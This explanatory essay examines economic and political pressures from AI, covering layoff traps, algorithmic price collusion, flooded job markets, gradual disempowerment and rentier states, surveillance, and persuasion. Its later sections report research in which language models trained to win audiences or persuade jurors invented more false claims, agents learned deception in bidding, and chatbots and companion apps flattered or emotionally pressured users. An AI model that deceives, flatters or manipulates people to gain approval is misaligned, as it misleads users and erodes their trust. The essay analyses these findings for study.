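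Suppose a firm with a team keeps 70 cents of every dollar of sales after paying for its AI, while an automated firm keeps 50 cents but saves $18 in wages. The team pays for itself when sales are above $90. If every firm keeps its team, local people have money to spend and each firm sells $100, so keeping the team is more profitable. If every firm automates, much of the money goes to an AI supplier elsewhere and each firm sells only $80. A firm that rebuilt its team would then earn an extra $16 but pay an extra $18 in wages.

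Both situations are stable, but firms make more profit in the one with teams. Which one they reach can depend on what they expect each other to do. A manager who thinks other firms are about to cut staff has a reason to cut first, even if nobody wanted to.

In this case a permanent tax is unnecessary. Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms pay a levy to firms that keep their teams, with no public money. Once all the teams are back, each firm wants to keep its own, so the levy falls to zero. They also find that when very few teams are left, rebuilding can cost more than it is worth. If the link between wages and local sales is weak, the prisoner's dilemma returns.

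In the model, a region buys its AI from outside. A country where the AI supplier is based would lose less spending, though little of the money it kept might reach the towns where the layoffs happened.

### What the employment figures show

So far there is little sign of either trap in American employment. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. In a Census Bureau survey, only 5% of firms reported any effect of AI on their staffing, and as many of those had gained staff as had lost staff. Firms that adopted AI tools for business increased employment by 10% over the next two years, although growing firms may be more likely to buy such tools.

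The evidence is more worrying for young people. Fortune reports that Stanford researchers found a 16% relative decline in employment since late 2022 among workers aged 22–25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. AI may not explain the early part of this decline, because it was still weak in 2022 and interest rates had begun to rise before ChatGPT appeared. When the researchers accounted for more of the other possible causes, the decline became notable only from 2024, when AI is a more plausible cause.

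The latest monthly figures are mixed. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, but that unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year before. The low unemployment rate is less reassuring because the labour force shrank by a million over the year, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Hourly wages rose by 3% while prices rose by 3.7%, so the average worker could buy less. Still, these figures don't suggest that layoffs are reducing demand across the whole economy, which should raise unemployment and keep inflation weak. Rainey also credits investment in AI with helping manufacturers add jobs.

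Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas open with Block, a payments company that cut nearly half its staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. The economist Claudia Sahm (2026) replied in *Jack Dorsey Is Wrong, Pro-Worker AI Is Possible* that Block isn't representative of American business and that Dorsey had other options. Some companies that blame AI for layoffs may also be correcting for hiring too many people during the pandemic, or raising cash to invest in AI.

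Falling profits alongside mass layoffs would be better evidence for the layoff trap, especially in industries with many small competitors, because cheaper technology normally raises profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that AI hasn't yet displaced workers on the scale the trap requires, and they describe their result as a vulnerability rather than a crisis already under way.

### How software learns to keep prices high

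When firms let AI set their prices, customers can lose while the firms gain. Suppose two shops each earn 10 a day when both charge a high price and 5 when both charge a low one. A shop that undercuts the other earns 15 for a day. If the other shop then matches the low price for two days before both go back up, the first shop gains 5 on the first day but loses 10 over the next two. It does better to keep its price high, even if the two shops have never communicated.

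Pricing software can learn by trial and error to keep prices above the competitive level. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and couldn't communicate. Each tried different prices and gradually favoured those that had earned the most profit. Pairs of programs typically captured 70–90% of the extra profit they could have made by acting as a monopolist instead of competing.

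To find out why prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and then both gradually returned to the old level. The programs had learned to punish undercutting. High prices were harder to sustain with more competitors, but even four programs captured more than half of the available gain. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, which would take centuries in a shop that changed its prices once a day.

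Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) looked for the same effect at German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Pricing software became widely available there in about 2017. The researchers had no list of which stations used it, so they inferred this from sudden changes in how often stations altered their prices and how fast they reacted to rivals. Profit margins didn't rise at stations with no local competitor. Where two stations competed, margins stayed the same if only one adopted the software, but rose by about 28% if both did. The increase began around a year after both had adopted it.

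If the software had just been better at predicting demand, a station without competitors should have benefited too. So the pattern suggests weaker competition, and the delay suggests that the software was learning. But the researchers couldn't see the programs, so they couldn't check whether the software had learned to punish price cuts or whether its makers had designed it to avoid cutting prices.

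Language models don't need such long training, because they have already learned a lot about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told models to maximise long-run profit in a simulated market, without mentioning collusion. Pairs based on GPT-4 soon settled on prices above the competitive level, and their written plans showed concern about price wars. Small changes in the instructions changed prices a lot, so a manager could raise prices with wording that looked harmless.

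Differences between competitors can undermine collusion between AI agents. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that language models kept prices about 22% above the competitive level when they were alike, but only 10% above it when some were more patient than others. Adding competitors also lowered prices. Real firms differ in many such ways, though they may also buy the same software.

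A fuel station owner can end up charging high prices without wanting to cheat anyone, because cutting the price wins almost no customers if a rival's software matches every cut within minutes. Competition law is hard to apply here because it usually targets agreements between firms. High margins could also affect layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that firms whose software keeps prices up might take more account of the demand they destroy by laying off workers, but would also have a stronger incentive to automate.

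### Applications that nobody has time to read

Job applicants face similar pressure. Suppose a typical vacancy attracts 100 applications, and someone who sends ten has about a 10% chance of getting a job. AI then makes applications so easy to write that each vacancy attracts 500. Someone who still writes ten careful applications now has a 2% chance, and would have to send 50 to get back to 10%. The number of jobs hasn't changed, so the extra applications only restore people's original chances.

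Employers have a problem too, because reading 100 applications at three minutes each takes five hours, and reading 500 takes 25. Many employers respond by letting software sort the applications. This gives applicants a reason to write for the software, which AI does well. Applicants who would rather write their own letters may have to use AI to reach a human reader. In 2025 The New York Times reported that people were sending about 11,000 applications a minute through LinkedIn, over 45% more than a year earlier.

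AI also makes a good letter less informative. Before language models, a letter that addressed the details of a job took effort, and capable, interested people were more likely to make that effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) finds that employers on Freelancer.com were willing to pay more for workers who sent closely tailored applications before language models arrived, but not afterward.

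Galdin and Silbert then estimated how the market would work if written applications gave no information about ability. Compared with the market before language models, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a simulation of an extreme case, not a count of actual hires. They also describe freelance jobs, which are often small, whereas an employer filling a permanent post can hold interviews, set tests and call former employers.

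AI can make screening either more or less accurate, depending on whose applications it improves most, according to the literature survey in *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026). In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a person or with an AI system, and human recruiters made the decisions in both cases. Applicants interviewed by AI received 12% more job offers and were 17% more likely to still be in the job a month later. A good interview may therefore give employers back some of the information they lose when AI makes application letters easy to write, at least until applicants use AI to answer the interview questions too.

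### Good-enough work

Fahn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to people who already have a job. An employer often sees the result of someone's work but not how much care went into it. AI makes acceptable work much easier to produce, while very careful work still takes nearly as much effort as before. It therefore costs employers more to persuade people to be careful.

In a simple version of the model, a successful project is worth 100 to a firm, which pays the worker only for success. Careful work always succeeds and costs the worker 30 in effort, while minimal work succeeds half the time and costs 10. The firm has to offer 40 to get careful work, because at any lower pay the worker would gain more from minimal work. At 40, the worker gains 10 on average either way, and the firm makes 60 from careful work.

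Now AI cuts the cost of minimal work to 2 but the cost of careful work only to 29. The firm would have to pay 54 to get careful work, which would leave it 46. So it accepts minimal work, pays an average of 2 and makes 48. AI has made both kinds of work easier, but the firm's profit has fallen from 60 to 48 and the worker's gain from 10 to nothing.

The firm and the worker would both be better off if the worker could credibly promise not to use AI. But at the old wage of 40, a worker who secretly used AI and did minimal work would gain 18 instead of 10, and the firm knows that. This is a commitment problem like the one between states. It should matter most where employers can't check the quality of work until much later. A worker with other good job offers is better protected, because the firm has to pay well anyway and gains less by settling for minimal work.

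### Will a few firms end up with most of the market?

The cost of training a large AI model doesn't depend on how many people use it. If training costs $1 billion, a developer with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, while one with 10 million has to recover $100. Large developers can also buy computing power on better terms and use data from their customers to improve their products, which attracts more customers and brings in more data. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue that such economies of scale push the market for the most capable models towards a few companies, even while those companies compete fiercely.

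More data doesn't always bring a lasting advantage. In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019) found that Amazon's sales forecasts for a product improved as the company collected a longer history of its sales, though by less and less. Data on more products brought little improvement. Search engines provide stronger evidence that data gives firms an advantage. In 2024 a US court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and found that its much larger supply of user data helped keep rivals behind. A year later the court ordered Google to share some of that data with competitors but declined to break up the company, partly because AI had brought new competition.

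Large fixed costs haven't yet led to one AI developer dominating the market. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the gap between the first and tenth models in a popular ranking shrank from 11.9% to 5.4% in a year. By Amodei's estimate, the leading American developers were still only months apart in late 2026. Anyone can also download open-weight models. But a market with several close competitors can still be very hard to enter, and the same few companies may supply the chips and data centres that all of them need.

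The industries that use AI could also become more concentrated. SIEPR reports that larger firms are more likely to adopt AI, and that only a few large companies have moved much beyond trials. If AI lowers larger firms' costs first, smaller competitors may have to sell or close. In the layoff model, fewer firms would mean less excessive automation, since each would bear more of the lost demand. But customers would probably pay higher prices, and workers would have fewer employers to choose from.

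## What happens to citizens' influence when the state needs their work less?

Citizens could end up with little bargaining power over their government, like workers who have few employers to choose from. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and obey the law without constant force. If AI did most of the work and the fighting, and taxes on AI companies replaced taxes on wages, governments would have less reason to keep people healthy, educated and content.

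Suppose a government spends 10 a year per citizen on schooling, and the extra skills bring in 12 in taxes. Even a selfish ruler would pay for that schooling. If AI takes over most skilled work, it might bring in only 3. A leader who cares about children can still pay for it, but a rival state that stops paying has, unrest aside, 7 more per citizen to spend on weapons or data centres. Leaders who think that difference could decide a war may come to see schools as a luxury.

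How much this matters depends on how rich AI makes both countries. If each government collects 50 per citizen, 7 is 14% of its budget. If AI raises revenue to 500 per citizen, 7 is only 1.4%, and a decent government could keep its schools without giving up much military strength. But supporting people could also become more expensive, because AI systems may compete with them for land and energy, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

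### How one loss of influence leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues use "gradual disempowerment" to mean a slow loss of human influence that requires neither an AI rebellion nor a sudden jump in AI's abilities. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also can't run without human work and thought, which limits how badly they can treat people. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

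For example, a ruler who needs thousands of police officers or soldiers to break up a protest has to worry that some will refuse, especially if the government has mistreated the communities they come from. A few loyal people operating autonomous weapons would remove most of that worry.

A government could try to protect people by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make people more dependent on the government just as it needs them less. A worker who loses a job can look for another employer, but someone who loses a state income may have no other source of income.

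Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of those profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and win laws that let them replace more workers. Culture may change too, as people turn to AI for news, advice and companionship and become more comfortable with its role elsewhere. Each change makes the next one easier, even if nobody planned the sequence.

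For a long time the results might look good. Kulveit and colleagues describe a country with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, which still holds elections. But its citizens would have lost most of their power to respond if services got worse. In the most extreme case, people couldn't secure even food and shelter, and humanity might die out. This extreme case is much more speculative, because although a government that doesn't need its citizens may well neglect them, it would take many more steps for humans to lose control of the government altogether.

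In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and companies that live on income from AI lose their reason to invest in anyone else. A country that taxed its AI companies to pay for a basic income might also fall behind countries that didn't. Drago and Laine expect humans to stay in charge for a while, so most people would first lose influence to a small group of owners and officials.

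*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a more sudden ending. It argues that many smaller harms from AI could weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. In a scenario set in 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and lost rights have built up for years. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust the news or their governments can't organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

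Spare power stations would help in that scenario but not against gradual disempowerment, in which every institution might keep running smoothly. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. That explains why a shock could spread so far, but not why people could never rebuild.

### Countries that live on oil

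Some governments already need relatively little from their people. In what political scientists call a rentier state, the government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil. It can keep taxes low and buy support, so people may demand less say in how it rules. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because AI doesn't run out and could replace the soldiers and administrators that an oil state still needs.

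Oil seems to help autocratic governments survive. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) cites an analysis that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil has a negative effect on democracy. Between 1960 and 2008, no autocracy with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became a democracy. An experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia provides some evidence about why. A treatment that involved taxation led people to monitor public officials more, whereas one that involved a windfall didn't. People who live on payments from AI profits might therefore watch their government less closely, though a village experiment is a weak guide to national politics.

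Researchers disagree about whether oil causes authoritarian rule. A badly governed country may fail to develop other industries, which would make it look dependent on oil even if oil had not affected its politics. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back to 1800, accounted for lasting differences between countries, and found no general tendency for resources to keep autocrats in power.

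Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data. They note that no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, so more than half of the period provides almost no evidence about oil's effect. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so at more than twice the rate of countries with it. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments seized oil income that foreign companies had mostly kept.

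This reply doesn't answer Waldner and Smith's objection, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, that studies of this kind can mislead if oil affected which states survived. Suppose oil helped small monarchies stay independent while larger neighbours absorbed similar ones without oil. The world would then contain many oil-rich autocracies even if oil had never made any country less democratic.

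If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who receives the profits from AI. A government that taxed AI companies lightly would still need taxes from its citizens, so it would have to keep listening to those citizens. But the companies would keep more money for lobbying, and the government would have less to support people without jobs.

The evidence about oil is also mostly about autocracies that stayed autocratic, while the countries with the most AI income will probably include long-established democracies. Ross found mixed results for democracies. In some studies oil makes them more stable, in others it has no such benefit, and in a few it harms only poor democracies or those with weak institutions. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared 12 countries that had an oil shock with similar ones that did not. Most of the 12 became less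 democratic in the long run than they otherwise would have been, but those that were already very democratic did not.

Studies of individual leaders and countries also suggest that oil's political effects depend on what a country's politics were like before the discovery. The University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing* describes a study of 1,255 leaders from 1950 to 2010 that found giant oil discoveries made leaders less likely to lose office only where democracy was weak. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* reports that a huge recent discovery in Guyana hasn't transformed politics in the ways the theory predicts. It may be too early to judge Guyana, because Ross finds that long periods of high oil income strengthen autocrats, while short-term increases have no consistent effect.

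Norway is the best-known exception. According to Drago and Laine, it gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per person in a public fund. By the time it found oil, it had been a stable democracy for decades, with honest officials and an active press. Steinar Holden, an economist who advised Norway's finance ministry, says it is hard to know how far other countries could copy Norway.

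Norway gives some reason to think that a good government can stay good after an oil and gas windfall. But about 70% of the government's revenue still comes from other sources, and Norwegians still staff its hospitals and army. Norway therefore doesn't show whether a government would treat people well if it needed almost nothing from them.

The share of revenue that doesn't depend on citizens can't by itself show how a government will treat them. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, one of the world's poorest countries, gets about a third of its revenue from mining, close to Norway's share from oil. This complicates a warning sign that Drago and Laine propose. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, and they say the curse will be taking hold when revenue looks more like that of resource-rich states.

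### When watching people becomes cheap

Autocrats with similar incomes can treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that rulers' policies depend on what they think threatens their hold on power. A ruler who fears an uprising has a reason to spend on ordinary people even without needing their taxes.

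AI surveillance could weaken that reason. In the schooling example, suppose closing the schools would cause unrest that costs the government an average of 8 per citizen. The schools are then worth 11 to a selfish ruler, 3 in taxes and 8 in avoided unrest, which is more than the 10 they cost. If surveillance halves the cost of unrest by letting the police stop protests before they grow, the schools are worth only 7 and the ruler closes them.

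Surveillance used to require many people. If one officer can follow the messages of 20 people, watching a million takes 50,000 officers, any of whom might leak secrets or refuse to help. If AI reads all the messages and refers only one person in a hundred to an officer, 500 officers are enough. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, were already concerned about AI that recognises faces and voices or predicts crime. They cite a 2019 AI Now Institute finding that public concern and regulation had barely slowed the spread of facial recognition.

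Officials who value privacy can come under pressure too. Suppose a monitoring programme costs 10 per person and prevents crimes that would have cost 3. Officials can reject it on cost alone. If AI cuts the cost to 1, the programme looks worthwhile unless officials also count the loss of privacy. An official who puts that loss at 5 should still reject it. But the agency bears little of that loss, which falls on millions of people who may never notice it, while a single attack that the data might have prevented could end the official's career. Once the data exists, a later government with fewer scruples can also use it.

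Kasirzadeh describes how surveillance could escalate, as people resist it and the government responds by watching them more closely. Democracies have already abused surveillance, and Kasirzadeh mentions the hacking of opposition politicians' phones in Greece and the use of Pegasus spyware against civil society groups in Poland. These cases look more like deliberate misuse than a response to structural pressure, and they targeted selected people and groups, so they are weak evidence about what cheap mass surveillance would do.

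### Would votes and foresight be enough?

Citizens' influence doesn't depend only on their work. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their support and many democracies pay them generous pensions. If votes can protect pensioners, they might protect everyone. But pensioners live in countries that still need workers, and most workers expect to retire, so a government that cut pensions would also anger people it needs. No country has yet tested whether votes would protect people if hardly anyone worked.

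Courts and property could also help. People who owned shares in AI companies would have an income that didn't depend on an employer or a welfare office. That would protect most people only if most people owned enough shares and courts continued to enforce their rights. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI may come to draft and interpret laws too complicated for people to understand, leaving citizens with formal rights that are hard to use.

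AI might also strengthen citizens by helping them understand a new law, check a budget or organise a campaign. Drago and Laine accept that AI could make it cheaper to run for office, and that people without jobs would have more time for politics. They think the curse can be avoided, partly by building AI that ordinary people control. But if the best systems are expensive, the state and the largest companies will gain more from them, and the government would still control the police even if citizens had the same AI.

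The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the people who would see what was coming and resist. People act on what they expect, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can start a run on it. Fear of losing influence could therefore lead to protests, new laws and political conflict long before AI replaced most workers.

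Kulveit and colleagues answer that noticing the danger may not be enough, because companies and states that resist the pressure can lose to those that don't. The AI developers who asked governments in 2026 to help them slow down give some support to each side, since they saw a danger early but said they couldn't stop alone. People would also have to act on their foresight before they lost much of their bargaining power, because a general strike is a powerful threat only while the economy needs the strikers.

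Jedlička's objection doesn't mean the future is safe, either. The "social singularity" of the title is a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, and it could involve serious conflict. The objection counts heavily against the idea that people's influence would decline smoothly and without opposition, but much less against the claim that they could lose it because of AI.

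### What to look for

No government yet gets most of its income from AI, so nobody has been able to test these views directly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of companies' major decisions that AI mostly makes. Those figures would measure how much work people had handed over to AI, but people could give up a lot of work and still control their government.

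Researchers could learn more by comparing similar democracies where taxes on wages shrink at different speeds. If governments listen mainly because they need people's work, the countries where those taxes shrink fastest should, after some years, spend less on education and health even as their total revenue rises. They should also ignore public opinion more often and make protest harder. If votes and courts are enough to keep governments responsive, strong democracies should show no such pattern, and Norway would be typical of them. Researchers would have to account for surveillance, because a government that had used it to make protest hopeless might appear to have satisfied everyone.

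Foresight is easier to check because its effects should appear first. If Jedlička is right, we should see voters and governments set binding limits on surveillance or on replacing officials with AI while most people still have jobs, and keep at least some of those limits when a rival country abandons its own. If governments repeatedly pass such limits and then drop them to keep up with rivals, the argument that gradual disempowerment will happen will be much stronger.

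## Does competition for attention push honest people to mislead?

Voters can protect their influence only if they can find out what is going on, and they learn much of that from people competing for their attention. AI makes persuasive posts, adverts and speeches very cheap to produce, but nobody has more hours in which to read them. Someone who sticks strictly to the facts may lose readers, customers or votes to someone who exaggerates. (Deliberate propaganda also misleads people, but it has a different cause.)

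Suppose two shops compete for 100 customers and earn 10 per sale. If both describe their goods accurately, each sells to 50 people and earns 500. A shop that exaggerates while its rival doesn't sells to 56 and earns 560, leaving the rival 440. If both exaggerate, each earns 500 again, but their customers know less about what they are buying. Shopkeepers who dislike misleading people would both rather have stayed honest, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

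Social media can add to the pressure to mislead. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) finds that credible posts on X get more total engagement, but less credible posts get a larger share of their engagement from instant reactions. X's ranking system treats quick and slow reactions as equal signs of quality, which helps posts that people react to without thinking.

### Training models to win an audience

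El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether language models become less honest when trained to win people over. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, with instructions to stay truthful. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, compared two messages about the same item and chose one. El and Zou then trained each model to write more like the winning message and, in a second version of the training, also to predict the simulated people's reasons.

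The table shows how the second version did on new material. A model that had learned nothing would win 50% of the time against its untrained self. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for misleading claims about products and for disinformation in the other two tasks.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
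| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's summary gives relative changes, which sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. The study's clearest result, "188.6% more disinformation" on social media, is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, or from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024.

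The sales result is much weaker. The summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The 14.0% is the relative rise in Llama's rate of deceptive pitches, from 2.3% to 2.6%. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times. It flagged about 18, 26 and 26 of those written before training and 28, 26 and 26 of those written after it, so the whole increase comes from the first check.

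Llama also became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, election disinformation didn't rise on average, but misleading sales pitches and populist language did.

El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, and the participants preferred the trained Llama's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. This suggests that the training made the model more persuasive to humans, but false claims can't explain most of the gain. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of the trained model's descriptions as misleading. Even if false claims had raised those descriptions' chance of winning from 50% to 100%, they would have added only 1.3 of the 6.2 percentage points above an even split. The rest may have come from clearer or livelier writing, or from vague boasts that GPT-4o didn't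 count as misleading.

The simulated audience couldn't look anything up, return a disappointing product or remember who had lied to it. El and Zou accept that real users might punish invented claims, which could make models more honest. They also didn't compare training for approval against a rival with training for approval without one, so the experiment can't show how much of the dishonesty came from competition.

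### Later experiments

A later study found a much larger effect, though it isn't a direct replication. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had models act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. Each model had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a simulated juror, and training rewarded it for increasing the juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. When the juror started out 10% convinced, one small model raised that to about 59% before training and 96% after. The number of invented claims per case rose from about one to more than six.

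The models invented more when the juror was harder to convince. But logical arguments were also associated with larger changes of mind, so lying wasn't the only way to succeed. Wei and colleagues got the best balance of honesty and persuasiveness by giving the models guidance on acceptable methods and penalising dishonest methods. The jurors were again simulated, and there was no rival lawyer to point out false claims.

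Lying doesn't always help a competitor. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents made competing bids. Before the agents could adapt from one round to the next, reasoning models told more elaborate lies but didn't win more often. The paper concludes that deception does win once agents can adapt.

Competition for attention may also change people. *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) describes a contest in which participants used bots to manipulate a simulated social network. Some switched from subtle persuasion to mass spamming because spamming earned more engagement. Afterwards, participants felt less bad about spreading misinformation, although their stated ethical views hadn't changed. But they had signed up to manipulate people in a game, so this is weak evidence about honest journalists or candidates.

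### Why chatbots flatter

Chatbot makers also compete for attention, and a chatbot can keep a user's attention by agreeing too readily. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users who tried the new version liked it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release, and it released the version based on the users' response.

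Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that people were also more likely to return daily to the version OpenAI chose. After its release, the most vocal users complained that it was absurdly flattering. OpenAI went back to the March version, but Sam Altman said that version was also too flattering.

The April decision shows that measuring approval can reward flattery, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was reacting to a rival. The events of that autumn are better evidence of competitive pressure. In August OpenAI had released GPT-5, which was less validating and struck some users as cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo set a goal of 5% more daily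 users by the end of the year.

But OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o in February 2026 despite strong protests from these users. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people, or 0.1% of ChatGPT's daily users, still used it every day, so the company had little business to lose.

Flattery is common across the industry. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In 800 live chats about real quarrels, participants who talked to a flattering model were about 25% more convinced they were right and 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to use the model again. But the comparison model disapproved of what users had done, so the study doesn't show how flattery compares with neutral advice.

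Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a flattering model with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, and found small effects. After three weeks, people who had discussed their problems with the flattering model rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. Those who used the flattering model spent no less time with other people.

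Serious cases seem to be rare, but AI has so many users that even a small share of them is a lot of people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations in which Claude risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. A company that trained on those ratings without correcting for this could make its model worse while its measurements improved.

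### Companions that don't want to be left

Companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, depend even more on users coming back. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said their companions claimed to need them, made love conditional on their investment in the relationship and kept pushing them to engage more. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) measured signs of dependence in 72 transcripts. Users often turned to the AI for comfort, but they treated it as uniquely able to meet their needs in only five transcripts.

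*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users over time and found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. People whose friendships were already fading might also have kept using a companion for longer, so the app may not have caused all of the decline in well-being.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users. Relationship-seeking versions increased users' attachment, and moderately relationship-seeking ones increased it most. A company that wants loyal users therefore has a reason to make its AI companion moderately relationship-seeking.

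### When real evidence looks fake

People who know that AI can fake a recording may stop believing real ones. Suppose voters think 5% of damaging recordings are fake. A politician caught on a genuine one can deny it, but voters will still be 95% sure it is real. If they come to think half are fake, the denial is as believable as the recording. A politician who would once have apologised now has more to gain by lying.

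The legal scholars Chesney and Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend". A false denial can help the person who makes it even if it convinces nobody in the end. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a military commander on trial for war crimes who says someone cloned the voice in a video of an unlawful order. Prosecutors may then have to spend time and money proving the video is real.

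But these denials often fail. The Sudanese politician Ardol dismissed an authentic recording by saying that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice, even a dead person's. One reply told him he wasn't important enough to fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found that the public trusted his post less than one containing an actual deepfake.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2017 study which found that fake news had little persuasive effect and mostly reached people who already agreed with it. If that is still true, the greater harm comes from people feeling free to reject genuine evidence. But the study predates today's AI, which can make much better fakes and tailor them to each reader.

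Doubt about evidence could matter most in a crisis that requires several parties to act together. In the stag hunt described earlier, each side had to be more than two-thirds sure of the other's restraint before holding back. Suppose a video shows a rival's troops going home. A leader who knew it was real would be 90% sure of the rival's restraint, and one who knew it was fake would be 50% sure. A leader who thinks there is a 10% chance that it is fake is 86% sure overall, so holding back makes sense. If the leader thinks that chance is 70%, they are only 62% sure, and they rush even though the video is real and the rival has withdrawn.

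Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call something an "existential risk factor" if it makes a catastrophe more likely or reduces people's ability to respond to one. Lost trust in evidence would fit that definition, but they only hypothesize a link between today's AI and such catastrophes. If governments have time, they can check a video against satellite images or send observers.

### When accuracy pays

Honesty can be more profitable when customers find out about lies and can shop elsewhere. Suppose each customer in the two-shop example will bring in another 5 later unless they discover that the shop misled them. An honest shop with an honest rival earns 50 × 15, or 750. If it exaggerates, it earns 56 × 15, or 840, minus 5 for each customer who finds out. Honesty is more profitable if more than about 32% of the misled customers find out. If each customer's later business is worth 20, that threshold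 falls to 16%.

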